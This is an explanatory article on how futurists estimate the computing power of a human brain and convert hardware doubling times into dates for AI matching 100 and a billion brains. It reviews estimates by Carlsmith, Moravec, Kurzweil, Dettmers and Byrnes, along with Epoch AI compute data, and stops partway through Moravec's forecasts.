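# Forecasts of artificial intelligence with the capacity of 100 and then a billion human brains by about 2050

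## What it means to count computing capacity in human brains

Some futurists use the human brain as a unit for measuring computers. In its simplest form, their claim is that one machine will match 100 human brains and a later one will match a billion, both by about 2050. The multiples and dates vary among authors. *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 *Scientific American* article, predicted that robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected $1,000 of computing to equal all the human brains on Earth combined by the same year. The publisher of a more recent Kurzweil book advertises a millionfold enhancement of human intelligence by 2045.

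In his blog post *Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio cites a bolder forecast from a 2022 article in the newspaper La Presse, that AI would become "a billion times smarter than the human brain" by mid-century. The arithmetic doesn't show that AI will be smarter, because it covers only hardware: how much calculation a brain does, how much a computer does, and how quickly computers improve. A computer could reach the speed of a billion brains and still do nothing useful if it lacked the software.

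### Neurons, operations and the brain-equivalent

The brain handles information mainly through neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical impulses called spikes. A spike travels down a long, branching fibre to synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and between 100 trillion and a quadrillion synapses, according to Joseph Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), which summarises an investigation for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

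The usual measure of a computer's speed is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation.

A brain-equivalent is the amount of computing capacity estimated to do the work of one human brain, expressed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). It has to be estimated because neurons do not perform floating-point operations. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a million billion) is more likely than not to be enough, within a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Kurzweil used 2 × 10¹⁶.

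Calling an amount of computing capacity "equivalent" to a human brain overstates what these estimates show. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge, which has no answer until someone specifies what the bricks are for. One can ask how many bricks would be enough to carry the same traffic, and studying the steel bridge might help, but the result will probably not be the smallest sufficient number. Similarly, a brain estimate gives an amount of computing capacity that would be enough to do what a brain does, if someone had the right program to run. A more efficient program might need far less. The unit also leaves out memory and the speed at which data moves in and out of it, both of which a working system needs.

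Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the near future of AI, rates it at about 15,800, in units that multiply trillions of operations per second by the number of bits (binary digits) in each number. Dividing by 16 for 16-bit numbers gives about 1,000 trillion, or 10¹⁵, operations per second. If the human brain is estimated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one H100 counts as one brain-equivalent of computing capacity, though the chip is clearly not equivalent to a person.

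### From a doubling time to a date

To estimate when computing capacity will reach a given number of brain-equivalents, forecasters assume exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. The doubling time is a convenient measure of the pace. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, twenty by about a million, and thirty by about a billion.

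The date then follows from one formula:

**year = start year + D × log₂(N × B / C)**

Here N is the number of brains, B the FLOP/s per brain, C the capacity available in the start year and D the doubling time in years. Multiplying N by B gives the target capacity. Dividing that by C gives the factor by which capacity must grow, and the base-2 logarithm converts this factor into a number of doublings.

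In a hypothetical example, a computer runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2026, computing speed doubles every two years, and one human brain is estimated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Matching a hundred brains takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ten times the computer's 2026 speed. That is 3.32 doublings, or 6.6 years, so the date is 2032. Matching a billion brains takes 10²⁴ FLOP/s, 100 million times the 2026 speed. That is 26.6 doublings, or 53 years, so the date is 2079.

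The time between reaching the capacity of a hundred human brains and reaching that of a billion depends only on the doubling time. A billion is ten million times a hundred, an increase that takes 23.25 doublings. The estimate of one brain's capacity and the starting computing capacity both cancel out.

| Doubling time | Years from 100 brains to a billion | If a billion arrives in 2050, 100 arrived in |
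|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 46.5 | 2003 |
| 18 months | 34.9 | 2015 |
| 1 year | 23.3 | 2026 |

A forecast that dates both milestones implies a doubling time for computing capacity. Going from 100 brains in 2030 to a billion in 2050 takes 23.25 doublings in twenty years, or one about every ten months. If capacity instead doubles about every two years, as Moore's law describes for the number of transistors on a chip, the two milestones can't both fall between now and 2050.

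An error in the brain estimate shifts the forecast dates by relatively few years if computing capacity doubles quickly. If the brain needs ten times more computation than the forecaster thought, the computer must grow by another factor of ten, which is 3.3 doublings. This delays both milestones by 3.3 years at a one-year doubling time, by 5 years at eighteen months and by 6.6 years at two years. Kurzweil defends the method by writing that even errors of several orders of magnitude shift the prediction by relatively few years. That is fair at the one-year doubling time he reported in 2001, but less so at slower rates. Going from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s takes 13.3 doublings, or 27 years at two years each, which is longer than the time left until 2050.

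The doubling time matters more for distant milestones, because it is multiplied by the number of doublings needed. In the example above, changing D from two years to eighteen months brings the 100-brain date forward by less than two years and the billion-brain date by thirteen. The formula also treats D as constant, but Kurzweil estimates that the computing speed a fixed sum buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. A constant D gives dates that are too late if the doubling time keeps shrinking, and too early if it lengthens.

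### Three things "a billion brains" can refer to

So far C has meant only "capacity", a word forecasters have used for quantities that differ by a factor of more than a hundred million. These quantities also grow at different rates, so a doubling time that fits one may be badly wrong for another.

Computing capacity can mean price-performance, usually stated as the computing power that $1,000 buys, which is the measure in Kurzweil's forecast. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates price-performance by dividing the combined speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, so $1,000 bought about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is about a tenth of a brain, if a brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Price-performance has doubled every 1.7 years since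 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. If the doubling time stays within that interval, going from 100 brains to a billion would take 33 to 53 years.

An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, so $1,000 corresponds to a fraction of a chip, which is not sold separately. The estimate also leaves out the server, the building and the electricity. Price-performance is best read as an index of how cheap computing has become, and it does not limit how much a rich buyer can assemble. At late-2025 prices, 100 brain-equivalents of chips cost a little over $1 million, and a billion would have cost about $11 trillion.

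Computing capacity can also mean that of the largest single system. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest known AI data center, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a doubling time of nine months between 2019 and 2025. The capacity of these systems grows faster than price-performance because their owners also spend more. The leading systems now contain more than 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars. "Single" is a loose term here, since Epoch AI names three users for Colossus 2: its owner SpaceXAI, the coding-tool company Cursor and the AI developer Anthropic.

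The broadest meaning is installed capacity, the combined speed of all the AI chips in the world. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which implies a doubling time of seven or eight months. The count is approximate. According to *AI Chip Sales*, also from Epoch AI, it covers five large chip designers, includes delivered chips that may not be running yet, and does not subtract retired chips.

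| What "capacity" refers to | Brain-equivalents, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| What $1,000 buys (end of 2025) | 0.09 | 1.7 years |
| Largest single system (November 2026) | 1.5 million | 7 months |
| All the world's AI chips (January 2026) | more than 15 million | 7–8 months |

On this brain estimate, the largest data center passed the capacity of 100 brains long ago, while $1,000 does not yet buy the capacity of one. Whether the 100-brain milestone has passed therefore depends on whether we count the largest data center or what $1,000 buys. These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so switching formats moves a forecast date by only about one doubling time.

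Some forecasts instead measure the computing capacity that factories produce each year. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the predictions in Kurzweil's 2005 book, reports a prediction that in the mid-2040s a year's output of computing will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. If humanity is ten billion brains, the round number Kurzweil used in 2001, that is 10¹⁹ brain-equivalents a year, or ten billion times the billion-brain milestone.

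### The four assumptions a date needs

Any forecast of the year a machine will have the intelligence of a billion brains depends on assumptions about the brain, hardware, software and how brains combine. Bostrom (1998) had already addressed the first three in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, where he worked through estimates of the brain's processing power, the time hardware would take to match it, and ways of creating the software by imitating how brains work.

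B in the formula is the brain estimate. D comes from the hardware trend and the assumption that growth will last for as many doublings as the forecast requires. People can at least measure both quantities or argue about them in numbers.

The formula leaves out the method that turns a fast computer into a capable one. Kurzweil concedes that such a method is needed, calling hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He favoured scanning a human brain and copying its design. The other main route is machine learning, in which a system acquires its abilities through training. Brain estimates cover running compute, the computation needed to operate a finished system. They leave out training compute, the total computation used to produce the system, which can be vastly larger because training means running the system over and over. A computer fast enough to run a brain-like system may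 therefore be far too slow to train one. Carlsmith gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that played about 5 million games of Go in training.

Bengio's objection to the headline in La Presse is also strongest here. Bengio accepts that machines smarter than people are possible but sees no scientific basis for predicting when they will arrive, since research can stall on a problem for decades or leap ahead after a breakthrough. Steady growth in hardware doesn't rule out either. Bengio also doubts that machines could become vastly more intelligent than people, because the difficulty of many computational problems grows exponentially. On such problems, a billion times more computing might bring only a modest improvement.

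Multiplying N by B assumes integration, meaning that many brain-equivalents add up to one system. That may be adequate for some purposes. But the world already holds about eight billion human brains, and they do not form a single mind eight billion times smarter than a person. People divide up work, misunderstand each other and repeat what others have done. Computers can copy what they learn from one machine to another, as Kurzweil stresses, and that could make them much better than people at working as one system. But their owners would have to let them work together, and the five companies that held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, are mostly competitors.

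## How much computation one human brain performs

The formula for converting a hardware trend into a date requires a value for B, the FLOP/s of one human brain. Researchers estimate B by starting with something measurable, such as the number of synapses or the power the brain draws, and multiplying it by other factors. Most published results lie between 10¹² and 10²¹ operations per second, a billionfold range.

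The fullest attempt to sort them out comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long report with its own estimates. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and grouped the possible approaches into four methods:

- Functional: find a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do, and scale the cost up to the whole brain.
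- Mechanistic: add up the operations it would take to model the brain's neurons and synapses.
- Limit: work out the most computing that physics would allow on the brain's energy supply.
- Communication: estimate how much information moves around inside the brain, and compare that with computers.

### Scaling up from one part of the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists know roughly what goes into it (light) and what comes out (spikes along the optic nerve, a bundle of about a million fibres). Moravec assumed that the retina's job is to detect edges and motion. He knew from work on robot vision that one such detection takes a computer about 100 calculations. He gave each fibre its own patch of the visual field and allowed ten detections a second, since people stop seeing separate images at about ten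 frames per second:

**1,000,000 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second**

By Moravec's figures, the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. He rounded this to 100,000 and estimated that the whole brain performs 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

The retina does more than Moravec assumed. For example, it anticipates where a moving object will be and signals when an expected flash doesn't occur. Researchers have since trained artificial neural networks (programs made of simple units with adjustable connections) to predict when the retina's output cells will fire. Carlsmith calculates that two of these networks need about 10⁷ and 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell, whereas Moravec allowed 1,000. For a million cells, that comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone.

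The scaling factor is also debatable. Moravec took the retina to weigh 0.02 grams, but another estimate is 0.4 grams, which cuts the factor to about 4,000. Anders Sandberg, who studies brain emulation, objects to scaling by volume and prefers to count neurons.

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | Whole brain, from Moravec's retina | Whole brain, from the neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
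| Mass or volume | 4,000–100,000 | 4 × 10¹²–10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶–10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 1,000–10,000 | 10¹²–10¹³ | 10¹⁶–10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 100,000–1,000,000 | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸–10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶–4 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith gives the right-hand column little weight. Designers chose the size of these networks, and nobody has shown that a smaller one would fail. One of them uses 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. An ordinary image classifier processes a much larger colour picture ten times a second and identifies the object in it, using about half as many FLOP/s.

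Kurzweil applied the functional method to other regions in his 2005 book. A model of how the brain locates sounds scaled up to 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain. A simulation of 10⁴ neurons in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, needed 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10⁴ per neuron. At that rate, the brain's 10¹¹ neurons would need 10¹⁵. Kurzweil added a safety margin of a factor of ten and settled on 10¹⁶ for "functional equivalence", meaning a machine that does what the brain's regions do without copying how they do it.

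Carlsmith estimated the brain's computation by comparing an image classifier with the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. The classifier, EfficientNet-B2, spends about 10⁹ operations on one picture, so ten pictures a second (about the human pace) take 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith supposes that a classifier of fully human quality would need 100 times more, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that this work occupies 1% of the visual cortex. The visual cortex holds 1–10% of the brain's neurons, so the work would occupy 0.01–0.1% of the brain, and the whole brain would perform 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Other guesses give 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith reasonably calls the guesses "very made-up". The visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, so nobody knows what share of it to assign to naming objects.

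### Counting synapses and spikes

The most common estimate multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes each receives per second and the number of operations assigned to each spike. Carlsmith's review of the literature includes versions by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, the physicist Max Tegmark, Bostrom and Kurzweil.

| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Operations per spike | Result |
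|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle (1989) | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
| Freitas (1996) | 10¹³ | 10 | 1/64 | about 10¹² |
| Bostrom (1998) | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 | about 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Tegmark (2017) | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 | 10¹⁵ |

The estimates use slightly different units. Freitas counted each spike as one bit and packed 64 bits into an operation, while Bostrom counted each of five bits as an operation. But much of the difference comes from the assumed firing rate, and the higher rates are almost certainly wrong because they would require too much energy. Lennie (2003), whose figures Carlsmith relies on, calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that 13 per second would use more than the whole body. Some neurons fire more than 100 times a second in bursts, but the average must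 be far lower. Lennie's own estimate for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is 0.16 spikes per second. If Kurzweil had used one spike per second instead of 200, his answer would have been 10¹⁴.

The same correction applies to Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁹ calculations per second for an emulation detailed enough to reproduce an individual's personality. He assumed that each of 10¹⁴ connections can reset in five milliseconds, which allows about 10¹⁶ signals per second. He allotted 1,000 calculations to each signal to cover interactions in the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. If neurons average 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same 1,000 calculations per signal give only 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ calculations per second.

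Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate has three parts:

**total FLOP/s = signalling between neurons + learning + other signals**

The guiding idea is that what happens inside a cell affects the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends. A model can therefore leave out most of the chemistry, as long as it produces the right signals at the right times.

Carlsmith assumes the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. The low estimate counts one operation per arriving spike, because a spike mainly raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, which a computer can do with one addition. The high estimate counts 100 operations, which would more than cover an estimate of 40 for the way a synapse's effect builds and fades over 20 milliseconds. The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

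A model must also compute when each neuron fires. The simplest option uses one simple operation every ten milliseconds, or 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The most computationally intensive option Carlsmith includes is the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the electrical currents through a neuron's membrane, which takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, these come to 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A simplified model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the same firing patterns, takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the same number of neurons.

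The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows how the brain learns. If it uses something like gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, learning might only double the computation needed to run the brain. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per spike for learning, which again gives at most 10¹⁷ operations per second. He adds nothing for the brain's other signals, many of which probably carry less information because they are slow or reach whole groups of cells at once. Glia, cells that support neurons and may also process information, are about as numerous as neurons, but one estimate is that each uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron.

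All the parts have roughly the same range, so Carlsmith leaves the total at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This could easily be too low, because he counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, while some simulations update every synapse at every time step. With millisecond steps, even one operation per update requires 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

It could also be far too high. Suppose someone who didn't understand computers estimated the speed of Nvidia's V100 chip by counting its transistors. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ of them and runs at about 10⁹ cycles a second, so one operation per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 200,000 times less, because each useful operation takes many transistors. A useful operation in the brain may likewise take many neurons. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies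 in only about ten independent ways, so a model of the network might need far fewer parts. Carlsmith finds the arguments for a smaller number more convincing than those for a larger one.

### The ceiling set by energy

Landauer's principle, a result from thermodynamics, gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts (20 joules per second), so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. An ideal computer with the same power supply could therefore do 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit. Carlsmith puts the figure at about 10²¹ for operations on 8-bit numbers, and about 10¹⁹ with the multiplier circuits in use when he wrote.

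The laws of physics don't rule out that matching the brain would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, because a machine can in principle carry out a long computation while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith thinks it is unlikely to take that much, partly because several of the experts he consulted were confident that it doesn't.

The brain seems to compute far less than the Landauer limit would allow. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Steven Byrnes (2023) points out that a nerve fibre spends energy along its whole length to carry a spike, which involves no computing. A typical spike in the cortex releases more than a billion times the Landauer minimum energy. For the brain to be near the limit, each spike would have to do work that could not be done in fewer than many millions of operations, and Byrnes sees no reason to believe that it does.

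### Communication inside the brain

A processor that has to wait for data sits idle, so the amount of information a brain moves around may say something about how much it computes. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures this in traversed edges per second (TEPS). To find a computer's TEPS, engineers time it as it searches a large random network and count how many connections, or edges, it follows each second. The brain can't run this test. But it is a network of neurons, so AI Impacts counts each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversed edge:

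**1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1–2 spikes per second = 0.18–6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS**

In November 2014 the best computer on this test, Sequoia at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reached 0.23 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, just above the low end of the estimated range for the brain. AI Impacts also compared eight leading supercomputers and found that they had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

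AI Impacts presents the TEPS figure as a relatively independent check on estimates of computation, but it seems less independent than that because it multiplies the same two numbers as the synapse-counting method. Only the ratio is new, and it reflects how engineers balanced the supercomputers of the early 2010s. Brains may be balanced quite differently. The test networks also average 32 connections per node, while a neuron has several thousand.

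Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when Carlsmith wrote, made a looser comparison between the brain and a single V100. He judged that the brain moves information no better than the chip, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The two estimates from the communication method therefore differ by a factor of at least 100, and Carlsmith did not check either in detail.

### How confident the estimates are

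Carlsmith trusts the mechanistic method most. Its range includes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which he thinks is probably enough to match a brain. He sees a less than 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. For one type of brain model, his median estimate is also about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. These probabilities are his personal degrees of belief, and he warns that the experts he interviewed may have favored lower numbers than neuroscientists in general.

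His full report spells out why no single number is "the" equivalent of the brain. The phrase could mean several things:

- The least computation that could do everything a brain does. Studying one brain can't reveal this.
- The least computation that could do it in a brain-like way. This depends on how brain-like the system has to be, and no particular degree of likeness is the obvious choice.
- The least computation for a system that engineers could actually find or train. This depends on their methods as much as on the brain.
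- The brain's own speed rating, as if it were a computer with a specification sheet. Carlsmith argues that this either reduces to one of the meanings above or raises new problems of its own.

A forecaster who writes "one brain = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s" has usually not said which of these is meant.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus are less certain and tend to give higher estimates. Anthony asked them how much computing it would take to match a human mind (*What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability*), and 122 had answered by about September 2024. Their combined median was 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 160 times Carlsmith's central figure. The middle half of the distribution ran from 6.8 × 10¹⁴ to 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and 4.9% of it lay above 10²⁶.

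The two medians measure slightly different things. According to Byrnes, the question concerns the computation that human-level AI will use five years after its first demonstration. Forecasters who expected the first such systems to succeed because of their size would give a high number, regardless of how much computation they thought neurons perform.

Byrnes argues for a much lower number. He thinks 10¹⁴ is a better count of synapses than 10¹⁵, because neurons with many thousands of synapses are not typical, and he allows one operation per spike instead of up to 100. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a simulation of the brain's signalling. Byrnes also thinks that simulating neurons is a wasteful way to get what the brain produces, just as a laptop would take orders of magnitude longer to multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator than by multiplying them directly.

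The Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, programs on 25-megahertz PCs imitated it well enough to play its games, but a programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful copy struggled to make it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz machine.

Byrnes would divide the estimate by perhaps 100 to account for this, giving roughly 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP/s. He admits that he doesn't justify this factor, and he defends only 10¹⁴, as "a very conservative upper bound". An Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, runs at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one PC with this card could run a human-speed AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, once people have known how to build such a system for a few years.

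The direction of his argument seems right, since engineers who understood what the neurons were doing would surely find some shortcuts. But nobody will know how much computation the shortcuts would save until then, and a forecaster who relies on that saving has to predict the software as well as the hardware.

### Neurons as networks

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers thinks all the usual figures are far too low. In a 2015 blog post, he argued that a single neuron does the work of a small convolutional neural network, which recognises images by passing small filters over them. His argument rests mainly on dendritic spikes, electrical pulses that start in a neuron's branches, so that the branches process signals before the signals reach the cell body. A model that treats a synapse as a single addition leaves out this processing.

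Dettmers based his calculation on the cerebellum, whose tiny granule cells make up about 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. He gave each granule cell a filter of 3 × 4 × 5 numbers, for three branches on each of four dendrites over five time steps. The cerebellum also has about 100 million Purkinje cells, which are much larger and have perhaps 100,000 synapses each. He gave each of these a filter of 10 × 1,000 × 5 numbers. His total for the brain is 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about a million times Carlsmith's central figure. Dettmers calls even this a lower bound, because it leaves out glia, gene regulation and the proteins that carry signals inside cells.

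Nearly all of the 10²¹ comes from the cerebellum, and it would be odd if that region did almost all of the brain's computing. It accounts for only about a tenth of the brain's mass and less than a tenth of its energy use. Carlsmith cites reports that some of the very few people born without a cerebellum have only mild intellectual impairments, although others are severely affected and many have trouble with movement. He still wouldn't leave it out of an estimate, since tasks such as surgery or calligraphy may depend on it.

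Dendrites may also add less computation than Dettmers supposes. Dario Amodei, another technical adviser to Open Philanthropy at the time, suggested that their branching shape limits how much they can compute. A neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and then decides whether to fire might use 1,000 operations for the sums and ten for the decision. If it had ten branches, each of which added up 100 inputs and made a small decision of its own, the total would rise from 1,010 operations to 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, it would rise only about elevenfold. But if the branches must make their decisions every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, they could increase the computation by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

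Five years later, Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) provided better evidence for Dettmers's view by training neural networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex. They needed seven layers with 128 channels each, which Carlsmith converts to about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain. When they removed the currents from one type of receptor, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

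Carlsmith takes this result seriously but doubts that it settles much. The researchers thought a smaller network might be enough. They also asked the network to predict the neuron's voltage and the exact timing of its spikes, and the brain may not depend on either so precisely. More fundamentally, something can be hard to predict without being good at computing. Forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, even though a hurricane can't be used as one. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a good test: teaching one living neuron to recognise handwritten digits. If that worked, the case for 10²¹ would be very strong, but Christiano is very sceptical that it would work.

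Dettmers also argues more generally that evolution should have made brains extremely efficient, because they use so much energy. He considers it arrogant to think that programmers will do better when they don't know how the brain learns. Byrnes still expects some savings in computation, because people have hardly evolved since they invented science, so the brain's design is presumably not the best one for doing it. Both arguments have some force, but Dettmers's holds only if the brain is efficient by the standards of silicon. Evolution had to build brains from slow, noisy cells, so even a very efficient brain may be a poor guide to what a chip needs.

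### Memory and bandwidth

Carlsmith assumes in his estimates that there is enough memory and bandwidth (the rate at which data moves) to keep the processors busy. He says that nobody can conclude from these estimates that a particular machine could match a brain.

Chips compare worst with brains in moving data. Byrnes quotes the blogger Jacob Cannell, who notes that graphics chips of about 2022 could do up to 10¹⁵ simple operations a second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes a second from memory. In the brain, synapses both store and process information, so the data hardly has to travel. Dettmers argued in 2015 that slow connections between processors would make some of the world's fastest supercomputers run a neural network more slowly than a desktop PC. That argument is much weaker now that companies build systems of more than 100,000 chips for AI, but each chip still does arithmetic far faster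 than it can fetch data from its own memory.

How much memory matters depends on how much a brain stores. One study that Carlsmith cites found at least 4.7 bits of information per synapse. With 10¹⁴ synapses, that would make about 59 terabytes, or thousands of times the memory of a gaming PC. Cannell argues on similar grounds that training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics chips instead of one, because one chip has too little memory. If he is right, and running an AGI also takes that many chips, then counting each chip as one brain because of its speed overstates the number of brains by a factor of about 1,000.

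Byrnes answers that the brain uses its synapses very inefficiently. He originally guessed that an adult stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information, partly by comparison with the size of language models. A graphics card that reads 1,000 gigabytes a second could read all of it 100 times a second. It wouldn't need to, since most memories stay inactive until something triggers them.

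In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes stands by his conclusion, but the correction weakens it more than he acknowledges. The card could read all 100 gigabytes only ten times a second, and they would not fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed.

Nobody has shown how to compress 59 terabytes of synapses into 100 gigabytes of knowledge, so memory is a serious reason to doubt that one fast chip is equivalent to one brain. It is a weaker objection to the FLOP/s estimates, which were meant to cover only processing speed.

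### From one brain to a hundred and a billion

Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, with 10¹⁵ in the middle, is the most reasonable set of values for B. Unlike Kurzweil's figures, it is based on realistic firing rates, and it doesn't assume that unwritten software will reduce the computation needed. The true value could still lie outside this range.

The estimates vary so widely that 100 brains at the low estimate need exactly as much computing as one brain at the central estimate. A billion brains need far more than one brain on any row of the table below, but the FLOP/s required still varies by a factor of 10,000 between the low and high estimates. The last two rows give Kurzweil's figure for detailed emulation and Dettmers's total as alternatives.

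| Estimate | One brain (FLOP/s) | 100 brains (FLOP/s) | A billion brains (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 10²² |
| Central | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁴ |
| High | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁶ |
| Kurzweil, detailed emulation | 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ | 10²⁸ |
| Dettmers | 10²¹ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |

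## The dates futurists have published and how they calculated them

The best-known forecasts use milestones of one human brain, a thousand, ten thousand or the whole human race. Anyone who wants dates for 100 and a billion brains has to calculate them from the growth rates the forecasters assumed.

When public figures predict that AI will surpass the human brain by a large round multiple, they usually mean a multiple of intelligence. In October 2024 Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, told a conference in Riyadh that an artificial superintelligence 10,000 times smarter than a human brain would exist by 2035, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *SoftBank's Son Says Artificial Super Intelligence To Exist By 2035*. Nobody can check the arithmetic because "smarter" has no unit. Most of the forecasts below concern operations per second, which can be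 measured.

### Moravec's brain for $1,000

Moravec was making such estimates by the early 1970s, and *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004) describes how they changed. He first compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and estimated that matching the brain would take about 10¹² operations per second, a million times more than AI researchers' computers could do. Intel had begun to sell a computer on a single chip, so he imagined connecting a million of them. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could do this in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he saw that no such project was coming, and he estimated that a supercomputer of the necessary power would take about 20 years.

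In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec raised the target to 10¹³ by scaling up from the retina according to the number of neurons. If the trend held, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that target before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. (In 2004 he remembered the personal computer's price as $10,000.) A 10,000-fold fall in price is 13.3 doublings of price-performance, so the two dates imply a doubling time of about 18 months. Moravec also wrote in the book of human equivalence in 40 years, or 2028, and readers still disagree about whether he meant only the hardware.

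Ten years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) raised the target again, to 10¹⁴ instructions per second, because he now scaled by volume. He expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. By his account, computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. A personal computer in 1998 ran a little over 10⁸ instructions per second, about a millionth of the target. A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings, which gives 2018 if each takes 12 months and 2028 if each takes 18.

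His target had risen tenfold since 1988, but his date had hardly moved, because he thought the price of computing was now falling faster.

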